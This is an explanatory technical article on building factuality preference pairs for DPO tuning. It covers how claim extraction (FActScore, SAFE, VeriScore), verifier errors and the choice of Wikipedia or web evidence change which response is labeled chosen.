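# Labeling factuality preference pairs by checking claims against retrieved evidence

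## How a factuality preference pair is made

Factuality tuning is a group of training methods for lowering the share of false statements in a large language model's answers. Many of these methods use pairs of answers to the same question, with the more accurate answer in each pair marked, to train the model to favor answers like the marked ones. Human fact-checkers can mark the answers, but this is slow and costs money, so in 2023 researchers began using software instead. The software splits each answer into short statements, looks for evidence on each one in Wikipedia or web search results, and marks the answer with the larger share of supported statements.

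### Hallucination and the limits of imitation

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Following earlier taxonomies, the paper distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The wrong birthdays are extrinsic. Some researchers use the word for any output that a given source text does not support, even a true one. The difference matters for automatic labeling because software that compares a statement with Wikipedia checks whether Wikipedia supports it, which is only an indirect measure of whether it is true.

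Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model to give a large body of text a higher probability. The loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" to show how loosely loss tracks accuracy. A model that nearly always continues with "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is extremely high if the training text words the answer differently. A second model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, is less accurate but gets a much lower loss because it gives almost every possible sentence a little probability. In an invented example, if the first model gives the observed sentence a probability of one in a trillion and the second gives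 it one in ten thousand, their losses are 27.6 and 9.2.

Cleaner training text would not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors by using the language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate. (The exact bound has correction terms, which are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated.) Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier cannot reliably tell whether a birthday is correct if it is missing from the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

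Under the theorem, a model can still avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know", but it will then imitate its training text very poorly. A later training stage with a different objective could therefore help, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests give that stage a poor target. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses no points by guessing.

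Training a model to imitate more accurate text may not make it more factual. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FLAME* with Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. When they gave the model retrieved Wikipedia passages to write from, the share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the plain model to imitate those better biographies, and it reached 35.7%, against 37.9% for a model trained to imitate biographies written without retrieval. A two-point gap on one small model is thin evidence, but one would expect the more accurate biographies to have helped. They think the likely reason is that the retrieved text contained facts the model didn't know, so imitating it trained the model to assert unfamiliar things.

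### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. In factuality tuning, the chosen response is the one scored as more accurate. The label is relative, so a chosen biography can still contain many errors if the rejected one scored worse.

To train on such labels, one needs a formula that connects them to something a program can minimize. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams from match results. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that one response beats the other:

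P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and ≻ means "beats". The hidden score, or reward, of response y to prompt x is r(x, y). The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

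Before 2023 the standard practice was to fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then to use reinforcement learning, in which a program samples responses and reinforces those with high reward. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. They start from the known solution of the penalized problem: the best model is the starting model with the probability of each response multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

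r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

where π is the best model, π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Since Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Maximizing the probability of the observed labels then amounts to minimizing the DPO loss (DPO is short for direct preference optimization):

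L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

Here, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns to response y given prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, normally of the same model before DPO. β is a positive number, and larger values in the loss keep the model closer to π_ref. E is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

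At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the loss on each pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1, the value Lin and colleagues used, and that training raises the log-probability of a chosen biography by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5. The quantity inside σ is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss on this pair falls to 0.31.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a training step raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that grows the more strongly the model favors the rejected response. In the worked case, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.27. If the label were reversed, it would be 0.73. A mislabeled pair therefore gets the most weight when the model already ranks the two answers correctly.

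The DPO loss has no term for truth. The formula would be the same if the pairs were ordered by politeness, and it doesn't account for how much more accurate one response is than the other. A model trained with DPO can therefore learn about factuality only from which responses are chosen for the pairs and how they are ordered.

The choice of responses matters a good deal. Lin and colleagues built one set of pairs in which the chosen biographies were written with retrieval and the rejected ones were the model's own. Although the chosen biographies were more factual on average, DPO on these pairs lowered the share of supported claims from 35.7% to 23.5%. Training a comparable model on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by an automatic factuality score, raised the share from 37.9% to 41.6%. Sampling both responses from the model being tuned, as the recipe below does, avoids rewarding it for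 stating facts it has not learned.

### The recipe of Tian and colleagues

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for human labels, which are expensive to collect for factuality. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers $4 per biography to check biographies against Wikipedia. Tian and colleagues, citing that work, give figures of about nine minutes of a professional's time per text and about $2,000 for 505 texts. At those rates, labeling the 2,960 training biographies described below would have taken about 440 hours and cost nearly $12,000. Making pairs from a new model's own answers would mean paying for labeling again.

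Tian and colleagues replaced the fact-checkers with software. They worked on two tasks, writing short biographies of well-known people and answering questions about common medical conditions, and used only people and conditions with a Wikipedia page. The biography set has 355 people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. The medical set has 150 conditions for training and 50 for testing, with six questions about each condition.

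The first step is to sample several responses to each prompt. Meta's Llama-1-7B wrote ten biographies per person and six answers per medical question at temperature 1.0. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities for each word, and 1.0 leaves them unchanged. The samples need to differ because biographies with the same claims would get the same score and yield no pairs.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then splits each response into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. In an example from the paper, a sampled biography says that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951 in Paris, and GPT-3.5 splits this into one claim about the year and another about the place. The split matters because Paris is right but the year is wrong (he was born in 1955).

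Tian and colleagues checked the claims with FActScore, which Min and colleagues had published earlier that year. FActScore checks claims against a knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia. It uses a verifier, a model that reads a claim together with evidence and returns a verdict. The verifier here is a fine-tuned Llama-1-7B. In FActScore's original implementation, a program cuts the subject's Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and retrieves five of them for the claim. It places these passages before the claim, adds the question "True or False?", and compares the probabilities that the verifier gives to the two words. A claim counts as not supported if the page contradicts it or never mentions it.

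The score of a response is its factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all extracted claims:

f(y) = (1 / |A|) · Σ 1[a is supported by C]

where A is the list of atomic claims in response y, |A| is its length, C is the knowledge source, and the bracket is 1 for each claim a that C supports and 0 for the rest. If the verifier supported only Paris and the opera house among the six claims about Yo-Yo Ma, that biography would score 2/6, or 0.33.

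Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. They chose biographies because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. They built the score to grade a whole model by its average over many answers, and they warn that the automatic version is imperfect in individual judgments. Errors in those judgments matter more when labeling pairs, because each label depends on the scores of just two answers.

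The last step is to form every possible pair of responses to the same prompt, label the one with the higher score as chosen, and drop the ties. For m prompts with n responses each, the number of pairs is

m · C(n, 2) − k

where C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of ways to pick two responses out of n (this C is unrelated to the knowledge source) and k is the number of tied pairs. Ten biographies make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the 296 training prompts yield at most 296 × 45 = 13,320. The medical set comes out close to that, with 900 prompts, 15 pairs for each and a ceiling of 13,500. These totals overstate the amount of independent evidence. Each biography takes part in up to nine pairs, so one badly scored biography can spoil nine labels.

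Tian and colleagues first trained the model to imitate all the sampled responses and then ran DPO on the pairs. This cut the error rate of Llama-2 biographies by 58% compared with Meta's chat version of the model. They also tried using the model's own confidence in place of Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues reused the method in 2024 with few changes. They sampled ten biographies for each of 495 people at temperature 0.7, formed all 45 pairs per person, and dropped ties.

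Retrieval is needed only to label the pairs. The tuned model answers from its parameters without a search step or added delay, unlike systems that look things up for each question. During tuning, Wikipedia influences the model only through which response in each pair is labeled as preferred.

This recipe scores a fixed set of responses once, before training, which researchers call offline use. In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses during training, and the scorer has to grade each one right away. VeriScore, a later scorer that checks claims against web search results, took two minutes per response, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had to cut that to under five seconds in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. By 2026 the online form was common enough that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used two versions of it as standard baselines.

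### Where errors enter

Offline labels can go wrong at five points, which the Yo-Yo Ma biography illustrates. In extraction, GPT-3.5 might leave "born in 1951 in Paris" as one claim. The wrong year would then make the whole claim unsupported, even though the city is right, and the score would fall from 2/6 to 1/5. The evidence can fail if the Wikipedia page omits a concert that did take place, or mentions it in a passage that the retriever misses. The verdict can be wrong even when the retriever finds the right passage, for example if the verifier accepts "flutist" because the page is about a famous musician. The score counts the wrong instrument and the wrong birth year equally, and ignores what the biography leaves out. In pairing, a rival biography with 3 supported claims out of 10 would score 0.30 against this one's 0.33 and enter training as rejected, although a single changed verdict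 would reverse the order.

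## What counts as a claim

Factual precision is the fraction of extracted claims that are supported, so it depends on how the extractor divides a response into claims. If one extractor produces two claims where another produces one, the same response can get different scores even when every verdict is correct.

Checking units smaller than a sentence is useful because one sentence can contain both supported and unsupported claims. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, sentences averaged 4.4 claims, and about 40% of sentences mixed the two kinds. A checker that gives one verdict per sentence could reject every mixed sentence, but then a sentence with one error would get the same verdict as a sentence that is wrong throughout. The checker could instead label mixed sentences "partly supported", but people may disagree about when that label applies.

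An atomic claim should contain one piece of information, but this definition doesn't specify what counts as one piece. For example, "Born in Rome in 1932" could be one piece or two. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that researchers usually don't fully specify how to split text into claims, and that they design prompts for different properties, such as coverage or atomicity.

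### One biography, two scores

Suppose that a model writes this (invented) biography: "Michael Collins was an American astronaut and test pilot, born in Rome in 1932. He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969." Everything is right except the birth year, which should be 1930. One can split the text into three claims or into eight:

| Coarse claim | Supported? | Fine claims |
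|---|---|---|
| Collins was an American astronaut and test pilot. | Yes | He was American. He was an astronaut. He was a test pilot. (All supported) |
| Collins was born in Rome in 1932. | No | He was born in Rome. (Supported) He was born in 1932. (Not supported) |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. | Yes | He was the Command Module Pilot. He was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11. He was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. (All supported) |

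The coarse split gives a precision of 2/3, or 0.67, and the fine split gives 7/8, or 0.88. The nested claims in the last row follow an example in Min and colleagues' extraction prompt, which splits a sentence about Collins in the same way.

Splitting finely can also lower the score. A second biography reads: "Michael Collins was American. He was born in 1930. He was a test pilot. He was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 12 mission in 1969." The mission should be Apollo 11. Split coarsely, this text has three supported claims out of four and scores 0.75. Split finely, it has four out of six and scores 0.67, because the wrong mission number makes two of the last sentence's three nested claims unsupported. The second biography is therefore the chosen response under the coarse split and the rejected one under the fine split, even though every verdict is correct in both cases.

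People also split text into claims differently than language models do. When Min and colleagues had annotators revise claims extracted by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, the annotators split claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences worth checking. ChatGPT produced more for 48 and fewer for 18. When the numbers matched, most of the wording also matched.

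Finer claims do not always get better verdicts. Splitting could plausibly help because, as *CREDENCE* (2026) describes, a verifier may accept a whole compound claim when the evidence strongly supports two of its three assertions, and miss the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this error recurred when its extractor left a multi-part statement whole. But when *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four parts and accepted a claim only if every part passed, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed and smaller fact-checking models showed mixed results.

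Later experiments suggest that the benefit of splitting a claim depends on whether each part has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence for every part made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered the score by about 0.07 on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions drew the model toward side issues.

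The three scorers described below all retrieve evidence for each claim separately, which is the more favorable arrangement. They also split text for a different purpose. These experiments produced one verdict on a whole claim, whereas a factuality score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, so the text has to be split into claims that can be counted.

### Three ways to extract claims

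FActScore has the simplest procedure. A program splits the response into sentences and sends each one to a language model without the surrounding sentences, along with eight worked examples of sentences split into claims. The model extracts every claim. One worked example, about a music producer who worked with Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw and Taylor Swift, yields ten claims, including one for each of the three singers that says only that the singer is an artist.

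Because the model sees one sentence at a time, pronouns stay in the claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This does little harm within FActScore, which checks all claims against the Wikipedia page of the person named in the prompt. But a search engine can't identify the person from such a claim.

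SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims with Google Search and so has to solve this problem. According to Song and colleagues, it extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, adding only a short task description. A language model then rewrites each claim so that it can stand alone, for instance by replacing "his" with the person's name. Finally, the model decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check, and SAFE leaves the irrelevant ones out of the score. This step is meant for claims such as "the Nile is in Egypt" in an answer about the Eiffel Tower.

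VeriScore, a scorer built by Song and colleagues, extracts claims in one step. The model receives a marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the question if the task is question answering. It extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to fill in names, places and dates. Its instructions are to extract only verifiable claims and to skip advice, fiction and subjective opinions. Song and colleagues call a claim verifiable if evidence could in principle settle it, even if a particular source contains no such evidence.

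A verifiable claim describes a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is therefore one claim, although FActScore's examples suggest making the year a separate claim. FActScore would probably split the Apollo 11 sentence above into the three nested claims beginning with "He". SAFE would put Collins's name into each of them and test their relevance, and VeriScore would write a single claim with his name, the mission and the year.

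The difference in granularity is large. VeriScore extracted about 2.1 claims per sentence from biographies written by GPT-4, while Min and colleagues counted 4.4 per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the biographies. From creative stories, VeriScore extracted only 0.03 claims per sentence, which suggests that it does skip most fiction.

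VeriScore's definition is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) adopted it for a faster scorer, and *Only Say What You Know* ran VeriScore with GPT-5 in 2026.

To compare VeriScore with SAFE, Song and colleagues showed three annotators the claims that each method had extracted from 120 texts. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and hesitated in 19 of those. This is strong evidence that VeriScore does what it was built to do, but the test favored it somewhat. The annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money, and that filter might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked.

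### The dispute over the relevance filter

Song and colleagues argue that the filter also removes claims it should keep. When they ran SAFE's full extraction on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant, and the rest to be tautologies ("Castello Maniace is Castello Maniace") or not claims at all. By their judgment, the filter wrongly removed about 13 claims, or 6% of the total. The sample is small, and Song and colleagues built a competing scorer.

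Song and colleagues' example is debatable. Someone asks how the most beautiful castles looked inside and whether a few were especially beautiful. The answer mentions Castello Maniace in Sicily and says it was built from 1232 to 1239. SAFE dropped the claim about the dates. Song and colleagues count this as an error because the claim concerns a castle that helps to answer the question, but one could equally argue that SAFE was right to drop it, since nobody asked when the castle was built.

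Newer evidence from a different filter supports the same conclusion. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to mark VeriScore's claims as relevant or irrelevant. Two of the researchers then labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing the model's labels. On the claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. A filter like this lets few irrelevant claims through, but nearly half of the claims it removes are relevant.

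How irrelevant claims are handled can change scores by more than the gap between two models. In their human study, Min and colleagues let annotators mark claims as irrelevant. Some of these claims had nothing to do with the person, and others depended on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia listed a television series, but Wikipedia did not show her appearing in it, so the annotators marked the claim that the series is a TV show as irrelevant. The published scores can be reproduced only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, where they count the same as unsupported ones. Based on the published label shares, leaving them out would raise ChatGPT's score from 58% to about 65% and that of PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine, from 72% to about 85%.

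FActScore's automatic version has no third label, so the verifier must label every such claim true or false. The opposite problem, in which a model raises its score by padding its answer with true but irrelevant claims, concerns what precision rewards.

### Non-claims and duplicates

Opinions and advice cause the most trouble for an extractor that treats every statement as a claim. SAFE's extraction turned informal texts into claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no encyclopedia or web page will support. Suppose an answer to a medical question contains ten factual claims, nine of them supported, and three pieces of advice. VeriScore should skip the advice and give 9/10, while an extractor that counts the advice as three unsupported claims gives 9/13, or 0.69. With that extractor, an equally accurate answer without the advice would win the comparison. Preference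 pairs labeled this way could train a model to stop giving advice.

An extractor that skips opinions can make the reverse mistake of treating a false statement as an opinion. The verifier then never checks the statement, and the response receives no penalty for it.

VeriScore also extracts text that asserts nothing. Amatya and colleagues show a biography of the singer Mindy Smith that includes a list of singles. VeriScore extracted the bare titles, such as "One Moment More" and "Come to Jesus", and marked them as supported. A title alone cannot be true or false, but a search will find the song. In the hand-labeled sample, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 extracted claims (8%) were not claims. The percentage isn't an estimate for all extracted claims, because the researchers balanced the sample between supported and unsupported claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones.

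A response may also yield no claims, which leaves its precision undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Amatya and colleagues tested FAITH, a training method that had shortened the model's answers to about one word. When they gave responses without claims a precision of zero, FAITH averaged 0.10 on a set of general factual questions. When they excluded those responses, it averaged 0.78. Anyone who builds preference pairs has to make the same choice, because a refusal with no claims could be ranked as the worst response or left out.

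Duplicates arise because the extractors work sentence by sentence, without a list of what they have already extracted. From one biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore extracted both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" and counted each as supported. Duplicates raise precision when supported claims repeat more often than unsupported ones. If three of four claims are supported, precision is 0.75. If each supported claim appears twice and the unsupported one appears once, precision rises to 6/7, or 0.86. Repeating all four claims equally would leave it at 0.75.

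*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a selection step between extraction and verification to deal with this. The step compares the extracted claims in pairs and never keeps two claims if one follows from the other. It also requires that a minimum share of the kept claims follow from the sentences they were extracted from. Among the selections that meet both conditions, it picks the one with the highest total weight.

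The weights matter for nested claims. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission in 1969" implies "Michael Collins was a pilot", so only one of the two can stay. If all claims weighed the same, the program might keep the vaguer one. Jiang and colleagues therefore weight claim c by how surprising it is:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

Here H is a set of statements that are true of nearly anyone in the domain, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A separate model estimates P(c | H), the probability of the claim given those statements. If that model gave "was a pilot" a probability of 0.05 and the full claim 0.0001, their weights would be 3.0 and 9.2, and the full claim would stay. In the second Collins biography above, the wrong mission number would then count once instead of twice, and the fine score would rise from 0.67 to 0.75.

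The same weights determine whether to keep a compound claim or its parts. In an example from the paper, a response states that a coin lands heads and tails. Checking the two halves separately gives the response a score of 50%, because one of them must be right. The combined statement is much less probable than the product of the two halves' probabilities, so the program keeps it whole, and the response scores zero. Jiang and colleagues report that their step makes several scorers much harder to inflate with repetition. But it adds two more models to the pipeline, one that judges whether one claim follows from another and one that estimates probabilities, and either can be wrong.

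### True claims that mislead together

Even a perfect list of claims can leave out something the response asserted, such as that the claims all describe the same person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley, written by Llama-2-13b-chat, in which he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer of that name was born in 1936, and an American football figure of that name died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the biography scores 100%, even though it describes a person who never existed.

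To study such cases, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and had five models write biographies from retrieved passages. Under their new scoring method, annotators grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, found the page that best fitted each group, and checked the whole group against that page alone. For two of the models, the new scores were 8% to 16% lower than the ordinary ones. The score for one biography of John Hemming, which combined a historian with two other men, fell from 100% to 71%.

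Chiang and Lee chose the names because they were ambiguous, so the effect should be much smaller for an ordinary set of people. FActScore's original software also checks claims against only one page, so a namesake's page can't be used as support. Web search has no such restriction. SAFE and VeriScore put the full name into each claim, but a search would still find support for "Dick Hanley died in 1970", whichever Dick Hanley the response was about.

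Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence in which winning a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's standing among the world's top martial artists. Splitting it finely could leave the victory and the reputation as claims to check but lose the claim that the victory solidified the reputation. A response could then get a perfect score even if it falsely presented one true fact as the cause of another.

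Keeping such sentences whole makes them harder to verify, because VeriScore accepts a claim only if the search results support every part of it, and search results seldom spell out a causal link. Song and colleagues found that claims from answers to general "explain this to me" questions averaged 12 words, against 7 for FActScore's biography claims. They expect long claims to be judged inconclusive, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. A biography that lists dates therefore has an advantage over one that explains why things happened. Their definition doesn't settle how to count the Norris sentence, which is why they call it a working definition.

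### Extracting twice

All of this assumes that an extractor extracts the same claims from the same text each time. Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice with VeriScore and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. A low rate of inconsistency per sentence could produce this result. The biographies from their untrained model averaged about 14 sentences, and if each sentence had an independent 5% chance of yielding a different list, only 49% of the biographies would get identical lists both times. Many of the differences could also be in wording alone and not affect the verdicts.

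Changing the extractor has a similar effect. Song and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate GPT-4's extraction, and its output matched GPT-4's exactly in 43.7% of 300 test cases. In the other cases the wording overlapped heavily, and the researchers who compared the outputs by hand found GPT-4's only slightly better.

*VetScore* (2026), a study in veterinary medicine, provides the best available estimate of how much imperfect splitting changes a score. It checked how a program had split 120 randomly chosen answer segments into claims and found problems in 11. The meaning had shifted slightly in five, the split was incomplete in three, a pronoun was unresolved in two, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these splits and rescoring changed the scores of the 11 segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

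An average shift of 0.006 is negligible when grading a whole model, but the two responses in a pair may score only a few hundredths apart, like the two Yo-Yo Ma biographies. A 0.07 change in one short segment would have less effect on the overall score of a response with many segments, but several such changes in one response could still reverse the pair's ranking.

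## What the knowledge source can and cannot confirm

The evidence retrieved for a claim may support it, contradict it, or do neither. Most labeling pipelines use only two labels, so a true claim that the source never mentions gets the same label as a false one. How often this happens depends on the source and on how the software searches it.

### Supported, contradicted and not found

In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to summarize hospital stays from patients' records. They distinguished three results for a claim in a summary: Supported if the records establish it, Not Supported if they contradict it, and Not Addressed if they contain too little evidence either way. For example, "Started broad-spectrum antibiotics for pneumonia" is Supported when medication and progress notes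 document the treatment. "Underwent coronary bypass surgery during admission" is Not Supported when the notes describe a different procedure. "Creatinine improved after fluids" is Not Addressed if the records mention the fluids and contain creatinine values (a measure of kidney function) but don't establish that the values improved.

Liu and colleagues use "Not Supported" only for contradictions, but in FActScore and VeriScore an unsupported claim can be either contradicted or not found. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also merges the two. It trains reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and checks the claims in those steps against Wikipedia. Each claim scores 1 if Wikipedia supports it and 0 otherwise, and the factuality reward is the average. A claim that no page mentions therefore lowers the reward as much as one that a page contradicts.

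A claim is unverifiable against a source that neither confirms nor contradicts it, even if another source could settle it. For example, a singer's Wikipedia page probably doesn't mention which street she grew up on, but a town register could settle it.

A gap in the source is only one of several reasons a claim may go unconfirmed. When Amatya and colleagues labeled claims by hand, they used "Cannot tell from evidence" if the passages were too vague, were cut off, covered only part of the claim, conflicted with each other, or were about someone else with the same name. They then counted these claims as unsupported, because the automatic verifiers do. A larger source would help with missing facts, but passages that are cut off require better retrieval. If a pipeline stores only "supported" and "unsupported", its builder can't tell which fix is needed.

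### One article, all of Wikipedia, or the web

The narrowest source in common use is a single article, as in FActScore. This misses facts on other pages. A biography of a film director may correctly give the running time of one of her films, but that figure is normally on the film's page.

Limiting the search to the subject's own page does keep out evidence about people with the same or similar names. Amatya and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa but soon began describing Kiri Te Kanawa, a famous soprano. The model had been rewarded for claims supported on the web, and this response scored 0.67 for factual precision. A search limited to Rangi's own page would probably have supported none of the claims about Kiri.

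A Wikipedia index covers the whole encyclopedia, and the retriever returns the passages that best match the claim, whatever page they come from. For one of their tests, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt an index of 33 million passages from a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia. With an index like this, the retriever can find a film's running time on the film's page, but it can also return passages about other subjects with the same name. The index has no information about people and events that Wikipedia leaves out.

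Any stored copy also goes out of date. Ren and colleagues used a copy from November 2023, which can't support a true claim about a prize awarded in 2024. It can also support a claim that has since become false, for example that a minister holds an office she left in 2024. They avoided some of these cases by discarding questions with words like "current" or "latest", so the model wasn't trained on those questions.

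Web search covers more obscure subjects and more recent events. Chen and colleagues sent claims to Google through Serper, a paid service, and used the results as evidence. Search results can change from day to day, so two responses scored a month apart may be checked against different evidence. When Amatya and colleagues compared a tuned model with its base model, they scored both in one session to avoid this.

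Web pages also disagree with each other more often than the paragraphs of one article do. Suppose half of the results give 1950 as someone's birth year and half give 1951. Under the rule Amatya and colleagues gave their annotators, conflicting evidence leaves the claim open, and an open claim counts as unsupported. A biography would then lose points for giving either year and would do better to leave out the date. Counting the pages that agree isn't reliable either, since many of them may have copied the same mistake.

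### When a prompt has no page title

Checking a claim against a single article requires choosing the article first. Ren and colleagues identified relevant articles while building their training set. They took questions from existing collections and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick out at most two important names from each. From "what continent does armenia belong to?" it would take "Armenia", which is also the title of a Wikipedia page. They then matched the names to Wikipedia pages and stored the pages' text with the question. During training, a retriever selected the passages most relevant to each claim.

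Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL's factuality reward doesn't work on free-form prompts. The reward looks up pages by title, and a request such as "Explain how vaccines are tested" (an invented example) doesn't come with a title. Without a page, there is no evidence for separating an accurate response from an inaccurate one.

In online training, this failure is easy to miss. KnowRL samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average:

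A_g = (R_g − μ) / (s + ε)

R_g is the total reward of response g, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A_g determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. If every response gets a factuality reward of 0, that part of R_g equals its average and cancels, so training depends only on the rewards for the right format and a correct final answer. On free-form prompts, the format reward was also constant because the model never produced the expected tags, so only another model's grading of the final answer still affected training.

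The same fault would be easier to notice with offline labeling. All responses to such a prompt would tie at 0, so Tian and colleagues' recipe would drop every pair, and the builder would notice that the prompt had produced no data. Searching with the text of the claim avoids the problem because it needs no title. Amatya and colleagues used a retriever of this kind for open-ended instructions when they rebuilt FLAME, Lin and colleagues' training method.

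### The same biographies against two sources

Amatya and colleagues also measured how much the choice of source changes the scores. They took biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and by five versions of it tuned with different factuality methods. They had VeriScore check every claim against ten web search results, then had the same verifier use passages from the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia instead. The comparison covered 489 people who had an article and for whom every model produced an answer.

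The untuned model's factual precision was .351 when claims were checked with web search and .140 when they were checked with Wikipedia. Both checks used the same biographies, so the difference comes entirely from the evidence and how the verifier read it. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. For the untuned model, the two sources gave the same verdict on 73% of claims.

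The untuned model made about 28 claims per biography, and web search supported 12 of them. The article also supported about two fifths of those 12, or roughly 5, so about 7 had support on the web but not in the article. About 15 other claims had support in neither source. Most of the agreement between the two sources is therefore on claims that neither supported.

The ranking of the methods changed as well. With web search, the untuned model scored slightly higher than the four tuned models that answered at length:

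| Model | Precision with web search |
|---|---|
| Untuned | .351 |
| FactAlign | .344 |
| FactGRPO | .342 |
| FLAME | .338 |
| KnowRL | .281 |

Amatya and colleagues call Chen and colleagues' online method FactGRPO. FactAlign trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. With Wikipedia as the knowledge source, FLAME and FactGRPO moved above the untuned model. The fifth method, FAITH, had the highest precision with both sources, but it made fewer than one claim per answer.

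Part of this change is a reordering of models with nearly equal scores. The top four models in the table are within .013 of each other, and none of the other three differs from the untuned model by a statistically significant amount. But with Wikipedia, FactGRPO scores significantly higher than the untuned model, so a researcher who used only Wikipedia would have reported an improvement that doesn't appear with web search. KnowRL was significantly worse than the untuned model with either source.

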